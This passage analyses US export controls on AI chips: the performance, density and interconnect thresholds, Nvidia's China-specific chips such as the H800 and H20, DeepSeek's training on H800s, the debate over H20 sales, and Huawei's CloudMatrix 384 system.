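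Adjusted Peak Performance combines the performance of several chips, as the Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out in 2023 when a company asked how the measure fitted with the newer limits on AI chips. By then, exporters needed a licence to ship a computer rated above 70 trillion weighted operations a second to many destinations. The control list also covered equipment specially designed to pool the performance of several computers over fast external links. But the measure still applied to a computer as the exporter shipped it, so a customer who bought several computers below the limit and networked them later was in much the same position as in 2000.

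### The interconnect test of 2022

The first US rule for AI chips, in October 2022, applied to a chip only if it had a performance rating of at least 4,800, calculated in nearly the same way as TPP, and could exchange data with other chips at a combined rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The data-rate condition resembled the idea that officials had considered impractical in 2000, but it applied to the connections on the chip itself, which Nvidia made, and did not depend on controlling ordinary network equipment.

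Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could comply by changing just one of them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia legally designed its chips for China to avoid meeting the interconnect condition. According to the commonly cited specifications, little else had to change.

| Chip | TPP | Interconnect | Covered by the 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
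| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | no |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 GB/s | no |

The A800 and H800 performed AI calculations as fast as the chips they replaced. A Chinese company could match the combined TPP of 1,000 H100s by buying 1,000 H800s, so on this measure it didn't need extra chips.

The slower links did reduce training performance. The figures in the table are for NVLink, which connects the chips inside a server and matters most when developers split each layer of a model across several of them. Traffic between servers uses a separate network, typically at about 50 GB/s in each direction per chip, and the 2022 limit gave Nvidia no reason to slow that network. A developer with H800s could therefore recover much of the lost performance by choosing a training method that sends less data over NVLink.

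### How DeepSeek trained on H800s

The Chinese company DeepSeek described this in detail in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, with an aggregate TPP of about 32 million. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, the fragment of text that a language model processes at a time. The rest belong to experts that the model doesn't use for that token.

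DeepSeek managed memory carefully enough to avoid splitting individual layers across chips, the technique that suffers most from slow NVLink. It still had to send tokens to experts on other servers. To hide the delay, it wrote a schedule called DualPipe, in which chips calculate one part of the work while sending data for another. It also wrote its own low-level programs to make full use of both NVLink and the network between servers. DeepSeek says this hid nearly all the communication time. Doing much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers made training faster and reduced memory use.

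| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final adjustments | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The main training took about 54 days. The $2 rate is an assumed rental price, and the total leaves out earlier research and test runs, so it isn't what DeepSeek spent to develop the model. In the company's own tests, the model performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading American models at the time.

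The report's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of the chips' peak speed the training used. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the main run needed about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Dividing by the chip hours gives about 340 trillion operations a second per H800, which is 35% of its 16-bit peak or 17% of its 8-bit peak. Meta reached 38% to 43% of the 16-bit peak when it trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s. Slow links may explain some of the gap, but Meta's model and methods were also different, and nobody appears to have trained DeepSeek-V3 on H100s for comparison.

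*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the company's later paper on hardware, presents the cluster as an example of what a smaller team can achieve by designing software and hardware together, while competitors were using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The cluster is good evidence that the interconnect test did not stop a Chinese developer from training a leading model. It is weaker evidence about very large clusters, because Meta had used eight times as many chips for Llama 3 and communication overhead tends to rise with size. The approach also took significant engineering effort, although a developer can reuse the software.

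### Why the Bureau turned to density

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the interconnect test in October 2023, more than a year before DeepSeek published its report. It had learned that chips outside the 2022 rule could be nearly as capable of training AI models as chips covered by it. The BIS announcement also cites public comments and recent technical developments as reasons. The A800 and H800 then needed a licence based on speed alone, since both have a total processing performance (TPP) above 4,800.

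Dropping the test without replacing it would have left buyers an obvious way around the speed limit. In the rule's explanatory text, the Bureau describes the problem as buyers obtaining "a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together match a restricted one. An official told Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, that the density test was meant to stop "chiplet workarounds", in which a buyer combines smaller chips to get similar performance.

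The test works because dividing a chip doesn't change its density. Suppose a designer divides an H100 into four equal chips. Each has a TPP of 3,958, below the limit of 4,800, and an area of about 204 square millimetres. Together they match the H100's TPP and use no more silicon. A limit on TPP alone would leave all four uncontrolled. But each still has the H100's density of about 19, over three times the 5.92 at which the strictest control begins, so the density test covers them.

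The designer can then avoid the controls either by spreading the same performance over much more silicon or by dividing the chip further, until each piece has a TPP below 1,600 and the density test doesn't apply. An H100 divided into ten, for example, has a TPP of 1,583 per piece.

### How much silicon the rule requires

For a chip that falls under the density test, the smallest permitted area is:

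minimum die area = TPP ÷ density limit

The table applies this to data-centre chips that just escape both 3A090.a and 3A090.b.

| Chip | Minimum die area | Number to match an H100 | Total silicon | Multiple of the H100's silicon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, for comparison | 814 mm² (actual) | 1 | 814 mm² | 1 |
| Just under 4,800 TPP, density below 1.6 | 3,000 mm² | 3.3 | 9,900 mm² | 12.2 |
| Just under 2,400 TPP, density below 3.2 | 750 mm² | 6.6 | 4,950 mm² | 6.1 |
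| Just under 1,600 TPP, at the H100's density | none (82 mm² actual) | 9.9 | 814 mm² | 1 |

The chip just under 4,800 TPP is unattractive because it would need four large dies in one package, as chipmaking machines can print a die of at most about 860 square millimetres in one exposure. The chip just under 2,400 TPP fits on a single large die, which makes that threshold a natural target for chips such as the H20.

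A chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 must have at least 500 square millimetres of modern silicon to escape the controls, but a chip with a TPP of 1,599 has no minimum size.

Factories buy and process silicon in round wafers, usually 300 millimetres across. A common approximation for the number of dies of area A that fit on a wafer of diameter d is:

dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

The second term subtracts the incomplete dies at the edge. Ignoring defects, one wafer yields about 63 H100s. The same wafer yields about 70 chips just under 2,400 TPP, with the combined TPP of fewer than 11 H100s, or about 785 of the small chips just under 1,600 TPP, with the combined TPP of 79 H100s. Small dies waste less of the wafer's edge, and a single defect spoils less silicon. The density test therefore means that the larger chip needs about six times as many wafers as the H100 to provide the same total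 TPP, but it doesn't affect the smaller chip, which can provide more TPP per wafer than the H100.

A real small chip would do worse than this, because the circuits for memory and links don't shrink in proportion to its speed. Nvidia seems to have designed at least one chip for this gap. Its L4, a small chip mainly for running finished models, has a TPP of about 1,940 on a die of 295 square millimetres. The 2023 rule put it under the strictest control because its density is 6.6. The L2, designed for China, uses the same type of die, but its TPP is one fifth lower, at about 1,540, which took it outside the rule altogether. Matching an H100 takes just over ten L2s and about 3,000 square millimetres of silicon. That's 3.7 times what the H100 uses, but well below the 4,950 needed at a density of 3.2.

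### What the density test costs a buyer

The additional silicon itself is not very expensive. At an assumed $17,000 per wafer, and again ignoring defects, the die in an H100 costs about $270 and the 6.6 dies that replace it cost about $1,600. The difference is small compared with the tens of thousands of dollars that buyers have paid for an H100.

Using more chips raises the cost of packages, memory, servers and networking. Power use can rise too, as the comparison of H20s with H200s showed, but part of the H20's power goes to its large amount of fast memory. A low-density chip doesn't have to be as inefficient as the H20, because spreading circuits over a larger area and running them slowly can save energy.

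The V100 passes the test, with a density of about 2.5. Most of its tenfold cost compared with the B300 comes from its age rather than its low density, so a new chip designed to pass the test would have a smaller cost disadvantage.

The density limits also become more demanding over time if the government doesn't change them. At a density of 3.2, matching the TPP of one B300 takes about 16,900 square millimetres of silicon, roughly ten times the area of the B300's two dies, compared with six times for the H100. The MTOPS limits lost this effect because officials kept raising them, whereas the chip thresholds appear to have stayed the same since 2023.

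For a buyer with enough money, however, all of this only changes the price. A company that wants the aggregate TPP of 100,000 H100s needs about 660,000 chips just under 2,400 TPP. Those chips use around 9,400 wafers before defects, compared with 1,600 for the H100s. A large chip factory can process tens of thousands of wafers a month. The company doesn't need a licence under entry 3A090 for any of the weaker chips.

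The Bureau wrote in 2023 that chips in the middle group, 3A090.b, could train large AI systems in the hands of "a sufficiently well-resourced actor", but it gave them an easier route to China than it gave the strongest chips. An exporter could notify the Bureau, wait 25 days and ship if the Bureau did not object. One notice could cover several shipments under the same purchase order. A chip just under the density limit of 5.92 and the speed limit of 4,800 could use this route. Its die would be about 810 square millimetres, the same size as an H100's, and 3.3 such chips would match an H100's TPP.

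Chips for gaming and other uses outside data centres are exempt from the density test up to a TPP of 4,800. At that limit, 3.3 chips also match the TPP of an H100, and the rule sets no minimum amount of silicon for each chip. These chips usually lack high-bandwidth memory and fast links to other chips, so a cluster of them would lose more of its peak speed. The Bureau added the exemption so that the density test wouldn't cover more and more consumer products as they improved. Improvements in ordinary computers had led to higher MTOPS limits for the same reason.

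## The Nvidia H20, a chip weak in calculation and strong in memory

Nvidia had samples of a replacement, the H20, within weeks of the October 2023 rule that ended sales of the A800 and H800 to China. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that the H20 was right at the rule's limits for both speed and density, and that it ran large language models over 20% faster than the banned H100.

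The H20's TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% below 2,400, the threshold at which the density limit drops from 3.2 to 1.6. Its large die keeps its density at 2.9, under the higher limit. If Nvidia had made the H20 2% faster, the chip would have needed about 1,500 square millimetres of silicon to stay uncontrolled.

| | H20 | H100 | H20 as a share of H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations a second | 296 trillion | 1,979 trillion | 15% |
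| 16-bit operations a second | 148 trillion | 989.5 trillion | 15% |
| Shortened 32-bit format (TF32) | 74 trillion | 495 trillion | 15% |
| Ordinary 32-bit operations | 44 trillion | 67 trillion | 66% |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 15% |
| Die area | 814 mm² | 814 mm² | 100% |
| Performance density | 2.9 | 19.4 | 15% |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB | 120% |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 119% |
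| NVLink speed | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 100% |
| Rated power | 400 W | 700 W | 57% |

IFP gives the H20's calculation rates and link speed in an April 2025 report on the chip. The other figures are commonly cited specifications.

Nvidia made its deepest cuts to the circuits that multiply grids of numbers, which determine the TPP. It gave the H20 a fifth more memory and memory bandwidth than the H100. Relative to its computing speed, the H20 has eight times as much memory bandwidth as the H100. Nvidia could also keep the H100's link speed, because the 2023 rule had dropped the interconnect test that had limited the H800 to 400 GB/s.

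### How many H20s replace one H100

The answer depends on which part of the H100 a buyer needs to match:

by calculation: 15,832 ÷ 2,368 = 6.7 H20s

by memory bandwidth: 3.35 ÷ 4.0 = 0.84 H20s

IFP uses a price of about $12,000 per H20. Matching an H100's calculating speed with H20s then costs about $80,000 and takes 2.7 kilowatts, while matching its memory bandwidth costs about $10,000 and takes a third of a kilowatt. An H100 commonly sold for $25,000 to $30,000 outside China, so H20s cost about three times as much for the same calculating speed but less than half as much for the same memory bandwidth.

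Real jobs need both calculation and memory, in proportions that vary. A language model writes one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip fetches the model's parameters again and performs about two operations with each. Suppose a model has 30 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each, which take up 30 GB. An H100 needs 9 milliseconds to fetch them and 0.03 milliseconds for the arithmetic, while an H20 needs 7.5 milliseconds and 0.2 milliseconds. Both chips spend almost all their time fetching, so the H20 writes about 19% faster, close to the figure Patel and colleagues reported.

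Companies improve on this by serving many users together. The chip fetches each parameter once and uses it for every user's next token, so the arithmetic grows with the number of users while the fetching stays the same. If the chip fetches and calculates at the same time, each step takes:

time per step = the larger of P ÷ W and 2PB ÷ F

Here P is the number of parameters (at one byte each), W is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, B is the number of users and F is the number of operations per second. The two terms are equal when B = F ÷ (2W), which is 37 users for the H20 and 295 for the H100. Memory bandwidth limits the chip below that number of users, and calculation speed limits it above.

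| Work | H20s needed to match one H100 |
|---|---|
| Writing for up to 37 users at once | 0.84 |
| Writing for 64 users | 1.4 |
| Writing for 128 users | 2.9 |
| Writing for 256 users | 5.8 |
| Writing for 295 users or more | 6.7 |
| Reading a long prompt | 6.7 |
| Training | 6.7 |

These figures assume both chips run at their full rated speed. The chips are level at 44 users, so in this simple case the H20 loses its advantage once a service is moderately busy.

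Two features of modern services extend the advantage to larger numbers of users. One is the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that the chip keeps for each conversation and reads again for every new token. Users can't share these caches, so each additional user adds memory traffic as well as arithmetic. Suppose every conversation has a cache of 1 GB. After loading the 30 GB model, an H100 has room for 50 conversations and an H20 for 66. Each chip then reads its entire memory at every step, which takes about 24 milliseconds on either chip, longer than the arithmetic takes. The H20 therefore serves about a third more users at the same speed.

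The other feature is the division of a model into experts. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, but different users' tokens need different experts, so a group of chips serving many users must fetch most of the model at every step. The chips fetch up to 18 times as many parameters as they would for a 37-billion-parameter model, but do the same amount of arithmetic. On H20s, calculation therefore becomes the bottleneck at about 670 users instead of 37. IFP cites a February 2025 news report that H20 orders jumped as Chinese companies adopted DeepSeek's models.

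When a chip reads a prompt, it has all the tokens at the start and can process them together, which it can't do when writing an answer. Each parameter it fetches from memory is used for thousands of tokens, so calculation speed is the limit. At full speed, an H100 running the same 30-billion-parameter model reads a 10,000-token prompt in about 0.3 seconds, while an H20 takes 2 seconds. A company that owns both types can use the H100s to read prompts and the H20s to write the answers.

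Training resembles reading because the chips process large batches of tokens at once. The ratio of 6.7 assumes that both chips achieve the same share of their peak speed. An H20 might achieve a larger share, since its memory seldom delays its calculations. If it reached 60% and the H100 reached 40%, the ratio would fall to 4.5. Extra communication and failures in the larger cluster would offset some of that gain.

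### Text generation as part of building a model

IFP argues that by 2025 developers were generating text while building models as well as after finishing them, so the H20 could help Chinese companies develop models as well as run AI services. It also argues that the US had written its thresholds when generation played only a small part in development.

Reinforcement learning is the main reason. In the version that developers use for mathematics and programming, the model writes many attempts at each problem, software checks which succeed, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The model may write thousands of tokens per attempt, so each adjustment requires a large amount of generation. Developers also use existing models to write synthetic data, such as worked solutions or rewritten documents, for training new models.

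Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and longer chains tend to improve their answers. IFP cites an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that inference made up 40% of the use of Nvidia's chips in early 2024, up from 10% six or seven years earlier. It also cites analysts who expected inference to take 4.5 times as much compute as training by 2026.

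The H20 is therefore useful for developing models, but it isn't a good substitute for an H100 at every stage. The initial training on large amounts of text still depends on fast calculation, and so do the adjustments to the model during reinforcement learning. A developer gains most from H20s if it also has some chips that calculate faster for those stages.

### What Chinese companies bought

IFP estimates that about one million H20s had reached China by April 2025. By then, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion more, which IFP converts to about 1.3 million chips at $12,000 each.

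IFP describes the order as more than six times as large as xAI's Colossus, then a cluster of about 200,000 chips. That comparison counts chips, but Colossus used H100s rather than H20s. The 1.3 million H20s equal about 200,000 H100s by TPP, or one Colossus, and about 1.6 million H100s by memory bandwidth, or eight Colossus clusters. The H20 chips alone would draw over 500 megawatts at their rated maximum, compared with about 140 megawatts for 200,000 H100s.

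NVIDIA (2025) reported H20 revenue of $4.6 billion, or around 380,000 chips at IFP's price, for the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025. A new licence requirement took effect before the quarter closed. It stopped Nvidia from shipping another $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter, and Nvidia expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue in the next one.

Chinese companies seem to have kept these chips for their own data centres and services. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) checked cloud companies in China and abroad, including Baidu, Alibaba and Amazon, and found none that rented out H20s.

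Tencent still treats the H20 family as standard hardware for running models. It recommends the H20-3e, a version with more memory, for serving its 295-billion-parameter model Hy3 on eight chips. The developers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, list the 141 GB H20-3e alongside the H200 as suitable for running Hy3 at 16 bits. They estimate that the model needs at least 708 GB at that precision, which is more than the 640 GB that eight H100s have in total.

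### Did Tencent train Hunyuan-Large on H20s?

The best-known claim about training on H20s concerns Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent released in November 2024. The model has 389 billion parameters and uses 52 billion of them for each token. Gupta and colleagues argue that Tencent trained it on H20s and that this shows that better software can defeat hardware-based controls.

Their main evidence is the README, the introductory document that Tencent published with the code. They report that it names the H20 as the training chip. IFP also found a mention of H20s in the published files but cautions that the accompanying instructions cover only fine-tuning. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a much smaller set of examples, using a small fraction of the compute of the original training.

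Gupta and colleagues also searched Tencent's training scripts for clues to which chips it used. The scripts use a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, a 16-bit number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation, and a direct data-transfer method that Nvidia limits to its data-centre chips. These clues rule out AMD chips, older Nvidia chips and gaming cards, but they fit an A100, A800, H100 or H800 as well as an H20. Tencent had access to at least some of the stronger chips. Its researchers named A100s in the code for an image model in May 2024, and the team behind one of its video-game models later reported using eight H100s.

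The evidence supports the claim that Tencent fine-tuned Hunyuan-Large on H20s, but not that it did all of the training on them.

Tencent could have trained the whole model on H20s. IFP estimates that the training took 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations in total. To finish in 60 days at 40% of peak 16-bit speed, Tencent would have needed about 11,400 H20s or 1,700 H100s. The H20s would have cost roughly $137 million, which a company of Tencent's size could afford, and they would have been about 1% of the H20s already in China.

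Software doesn't remove this difference in numbers. Most of the techniques that Gupta and colleagues describe, such as 16-bit arithmetic and splitting a model's data across chips, also work on H100s. They make a given amount of hardware more productive for everyone. (The paper also gives the H20 three-quarters of the H100's performance, which is far too high for the matrix arithmetic used in training, where the H20's rating is 15% of the H100's.)

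### The licence requirement of April 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's regulatory filing (NVIDIA, 2025), the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two. The filing gives no numbers for these limits, so the H20's memory bandwidth of 4.0 TB/s and interconnect bandwidth of 900 GB/s served as the reference points. A chip could now need a licence because of either bandwidth, even if its TPP and density were below every published threshold.

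The government made this change by informing the company directly, a method that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security impose a licence requirement on a named exporter without publishing a new rule. AMD's MI308 chip also needed a licence, according to Fortune (2025).

Officials said they imposed the requirement because Chinese buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer. US rules already prohibited exports for that purpose. They define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations a second within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP calculates that 2,700 H20s reach that speed and would fit in about 15,300 cubic feet, including the aisles between racks. To stay within the rule, the three companies would have had to split their order among almost 500 separate clusters.

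IFP's calculation uses the H20's rate for the shortened 32-bit format. Using the chip's rate for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the threshold would be about 4,500 chips and there would be about 300 clusters. It would still be strange for three companies to build that many small clusters when large ones are more efficient, so IFP's suspicion was reasonable even if its threshold was too low.

Nvidia had responded with weaker chips in 2022 and 2023, but in May Huang said, "We cannot reduce Hopper further to comply," according to The Decoder. Hopper is the generation that includes the H100, H200 and H20. Nvidia first expected a charge of $5.5 billion for unsold chips and purchase commitments, and eventually recorded $4.5 billion.

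A limit on memory bandwidth has the same weakness as a limit on TPP, because it applies to one chip at a time. Four chips with a bandwidth of 1 TB/s each can together fetch parameters as fast as one H20. The buyer has to divide the model among them and pay for the extra links, and the chips have to exchange results for every token. Those exchanges slow down the replies, so substitution probably works less well here than in training. However, the requirement does not limit how many such chips a company can buy.

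### The reversal and Beijing's response

The ban lasted about three months in practice. In July 2025, after Huang met President Trump, Nvidia announced that it had the government's assurance of licences and hoped to start deliveries soon (Brookings, *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire*, 2025). Fortune (2025) describes the change as part of a trade truce with China.

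The government granted the licences in August for certain products and certain customers, according to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026). Officials said they expected to receive at least 15% of the revenue, but they never published a regulation requiring it. Nvidia earned only about $60 million from H20s under these licences, roughly the price of 5,000 chips. In May 2025 it had expected the restriction to cost over a hundred times that amount in a single quarter.

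According to Nvidia's report, China's government encouraged companies to buy from Chinese suppliers and discouraged them from buying, importing or using Nvidia's data-centre chips, including those designed to comply with US rules. Nvidia concluded that it couldn't offer a competitive chip that both the US and Chinese governments would approve.

The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reported that in late 2026 US policy still allowed vetted Chinese companies to buy the H20 and the stronger H200, which had become eligible for licences that January. But in November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

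### Should the United States sell the H20 to China?

IFP argues for a ban on the grounds that the H20 is strong at inference and has no Chinese equivalent. It cites reports that Huawei's Ascend 910C achieves about 60% of the H100's inference performance, which would put it well behind the H20. Huawei also had trouble making enough 910Cs. IFP estimated that Huawei's stockpile of processor dies and HBM would cover only about one million of them. US law lets the government treat a control as ineffective if foreign suppliers can provide comparable goods in sufficient quantities, and IFP argues that Huawei could not.

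The H20's memory strengthens this argument. The US restricted exports of HBM stacks to China in December 2024, but companies there could still buy the same kind of memory inside an H20. The 1.3 million chips on order would have contained about 128 million GB of it, as much as a million 910Cs contain. Huawei couldn't remove the stacks and put them in its own processors, but Chinese companies could use the H20s for the work that most needs fast memory. IFP proposed two ways to close this gap. The government could control any data-centre chip packaged with HBM that would need a licence if exported separately, which would be the simpler option. Or it could add memory bandwidth to the published thresholds, which would be easier to adjust as chips improve.

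IFP adds that selling H20s to China reduces the supply of chips elsewhere. Nvidia had more orders than it could fill, and an H20 uses a die as large as an H100's but provides only 15% of the H100's TPP. The reduction would be smaller if Nvidia made some H20s from dies with too many defects to be used in an H100.

Brookings takes the opposite view. It argues that a shortage of American chips gives Huawei a larger market and therefore more reason to invest, which will eventually weaken the United States' lead. It adds that Huawei sells phones, computers and other devices in many countries, and that as AI systems increasingly divide their work between such devices and data centres, buyers of those devices may prefer Huawei's data-centre chips too, unless American chips are clearly better. It recommends letting Nvidia and AMD sell China chips that are highly capable but not their best.

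Nvidia makes a similar argument in its annual report. By the end of January 2026 it was effectively shut out of China's data-centre market, and it believes this helped its competitors attract more developers and customers, which could make those competitors stronger worldwide. Nvidia has a financial interest in the question, but the mechanism is plausible because developers write software for the chips they have, and software is one of Huawei's main weaknesses.

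IFP and Brookings disagree partly because they consider different periods. IFP's evidence covers the next few years, when limited factory capacity and memory supply mean that extra demand could do little to raise Huawei's output. Brookings looks further ahead, to when higher sales could pay for new factories and better designs. A ban could leave China with less compute in 2026 but a stronger chip industry in 2035.

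Gupta and colleagues reject the choice between selling and banning. They expect chipmakers to keep designing products just below any new threshold, and Chinese companies to keep stockpiling, smuggling and improving their software. They recommend that the government identify the harmful uses of AI that concern it and regularly test how well models trained on limited hardware can perform them. The tests would show officials how far China had progressed but would not slow that progress.

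Events since August 2025 count in one respect against the Brookings argument that access to H20s reduces China's incentive to replace American chips. If that were so, Beijing should have welcomed or at least tolerated Washington's reversal of the April ban. Instead it discouraged purchases, even though Chinese companies had recently ordered $16 billion worth of H20s. Defenders of sales can answer that the ban had already convinced Beijing that American supply was unreliable, and nobody can test what Beijing would have done without it. But China was promoting its own chips long before 2025, and by the time Washington offered the H20 again, permission alone was no longer enough to win back the market.

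## Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and the use of many weaker chips as one system

In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) of SemiAnalysis, a chip and data centre research firm, describe a Chinese system that beat Nvidia's best on several measures. The paper appeared in April 2025, a week after the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 contains 384 Ascend 910C chips, each about a third as fast as the Blackwell chips in Nvidia's rival system, the GB200 NVL72. Huawei makes up the difference by using more than five times as many chips.

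The CloudMatrix's distinguishing feature is links fast enough for software to treat its 384 chips as one large computer. Huawei calls this kind of system a SuperPoD or supernode, and also sells this one as the Atlas 900.

### How the chips are connected

Each 910C has two identical processor dies and eight stacks of memory in one package. Each server holds eight of these chips and four ordinary processors, and 48 servers fill 12 racks. Four more racks hold only network switches.

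*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which every server has seven switch chips on its board, each connected to 16 larger switches in the four network racks. Each larger switch has 48 ports, one for every server. A message between servers therefore passes through three switches, one in the sending server, one in the network racks and one in the receiving server. The whole system has 448 switch chips, more than one for every AI chip.

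All the chips can send data at full speed at the same time, because the links leaving a server carry as much as the links inside it. Huawei says bandwidth is less than 3% lower between servers than within a server, and that the extra delay is under a microsecond. Any chip can read the memory of any other chip directly.

Chips use a separate, slower network to reach anything outside the system. SemiAnalysis puts each chip's bandwidth at 2,800 gigabits per second inside the system and 400 outside it. The H100's internal links are somewhat faster than the 910C's, but in a standard server they connect each H100 to only seven others.

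At these speeds copper cables work only over a very short distance, so Nvidia packs its 72 chips into a single rack. Huawei's system spans 16 racks and uses optical fibre, with a transceiver at each end of a link to convert electrical signals to light and back. Patel and colleagues estimate that it has 6,912 transceivers of 400 gigabits per second each. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives the same number but rates them at 800 gigabits per second. The 400-gigabit rating fits the other figures better, because seven links at that speed provide exactly 2,800 gigabits per second per chip, and a transceiver at each end makes 14 per chip, the number in SemiAnalysis's subtitle.

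In 2022 Nvidia announced a similar system that would link 256 H100s with optical cables and two layers of switches, but according to Patel and colleagues it dropped the product because the many transceivers made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. The CloudMatrix has roughly 3,450 optical links, and if each lasted five years on average, one would fail about every 13 hours. Huawei needs software that can keep a job running when a link fails, and SemiAnalysis considers such software one of China's strengths.

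### Why fast links help weak chips run a large model

DeepSeek-R1 has the same structure and size as DeepSeek-V3. At 8 bits per parameter it takes up 671 GB, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight 910Cs. But most layers of the model have 256 experts, so each of the server's 16 dies would have to store 16 experts from every such layer, or about 40 GB of parameters. In a busy service, nearly all the experts are in use at every step. A die with a memory bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s needs about 25 milliseconds to fetch 40 GB, which is too long if a user expects a new token every 15 or 20 milliseconds.

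Spreading the experts over 256 dies leaves one expert per layer on each die. Together, the experts on a die take up about 2.6 GB, which it can read from memory in less than two milliseconds. The chips read different parts of the model at the same time, so each chip's low memory bandwidth matters much less.

The disadvantage is that every token has to travel between chips. DeepSeek-R1 represents a token as 7,168 numbers and sends them to eight experts in each of 58 layers. If the numbers go out at 8 bits and the results come back at 16 bits, the total is:

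8 experts × 58 layers × 7,168 numbers × 3 bytes ≈ 10 MB per token

A chip serving 96 users at once would exchange almost 1 GB of data with other chips every time it wrote one token for each user. This would take about 3 milliseconds over CloudMatrix's internal links and 19 over the slower external network. Developers can hide some of the delay by having the chip calculate for one group of users while it sends data for another, but part of the delay remains when the transfer takes longer than the calculation.

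The fast links help but aren't essential. DeepSeek serves its models on groups of 144 H800s, with only 400 gigabits per second between servers, and schedules the work carefully to hide the time spent on communication. Even on Huawei's system, sending tokens to experts and collecting the results takes at least a quarter of the time spent on the expert layers, according to *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), by a Huawei team.

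Training benefits for a similar reason. On a CloudMatrix, developers can split individual layers across several servers, which gives them more ways to divide a model too large for a few weak chips.

### Comparison with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72

The table uses SemiAnalysis's estimates, as Tom's Hardware reported them. Speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic without the "sparse" bonus.

| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | CloudMatrix as a multiple |
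|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
| Racks | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| Speed per chip | 2.5 petaflops | 0.78 petaflops | 0.3 |
| Total speed | 180 petaflops | 300 petaflops | 1.7 |
| Total memory | 13.8 TB | 49.2 TB | 3.6 |
| Total memory bandwidth | 576 TB/s | 1,229 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Total bandwidth of internal links, one way | 65 TB/s | 134 TB/s | 2.1 |
| Power | 145 kW | 559 kW | 3.9 |
| Power per petaflop | 0.81 kW | 1.87 kW | 2.3 |

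A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. The totals are simple multiplication: 384 chips at 0.78 petaflops give 300, and 72 chips at 2.5 give 180. Dividing power by speed gives the energy per operation:

559 kW ÷ 300 petaflops = 1.87 joules per trillion operations

145 kW ÷ 180 petaflops = 0.81 joules per trillion operations

The CloudMatrix therefore uses about 2.3 times as much energy for the same calculation. SemiAnalysis has also given this ratio as 2.6 in the subtitle of its article and 2.5 in the text, where it puts the total power at 4.1 times Nvidia's. All three ratios are consistent with the same speeds, so the difference probably comes from the power estimates. If the CloudMatrix draws 559 kW, the NVL72 would have to draw about 136 kW for a ratio of 2.5 and 129 kW for 2.6. Other published figures for the NVL72 are often between 120 and 132 kW. SemiAnalysis may have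 revised one of its estimates without updating every sentence, and any ratio from 2.3 to 2.6 is reasonable given the uncertainty.

Huawei has confirmed the number of chips and racks and the network layout. The 559 kW power draw and the speed of 300 petaflops are outside estimates, although Huawei's own test results support the speed. Zuo and colleagues divide their results by the chip's peak speed, which implies a peak of about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 750 trillion at 16 bits. The whole system would then reach 289 petaflops, 4% less than SemiAnalysis estimated.

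The comparison also depends on the number format, as it did with the B300 and H200. Both systems run about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so the ratio between their speeds stays the same. But Nvidia's chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the 910C can't. heise's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* cites a 4-bit speed of 1,440 petaflops for the NVL72. That is Nvidia's sparse rate, so the ordinary rate is half that, 720 petaflops. The CloudMatrix reaches 600 at 8 bits. For a service that can use 4-bit numbers, Nvidia's single rack is faster than Huawei's 16, and the CloudMatrix uses 4.6 times as much energy per operation.

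It takes 231 of Huawei's 910Cs to match the 16-bit speed of one NVL72, 180 to match its memory bandwidth and 108 to match its memory. The number of H20s needed to replace an H100 varies more depending on the measure. The 910C is weaker than the NVL72's chips in every respect, but its shortfall is more even than the H20's, so a buyer can use it for both training and inference.

### Cheap electricity in place of efficient chips

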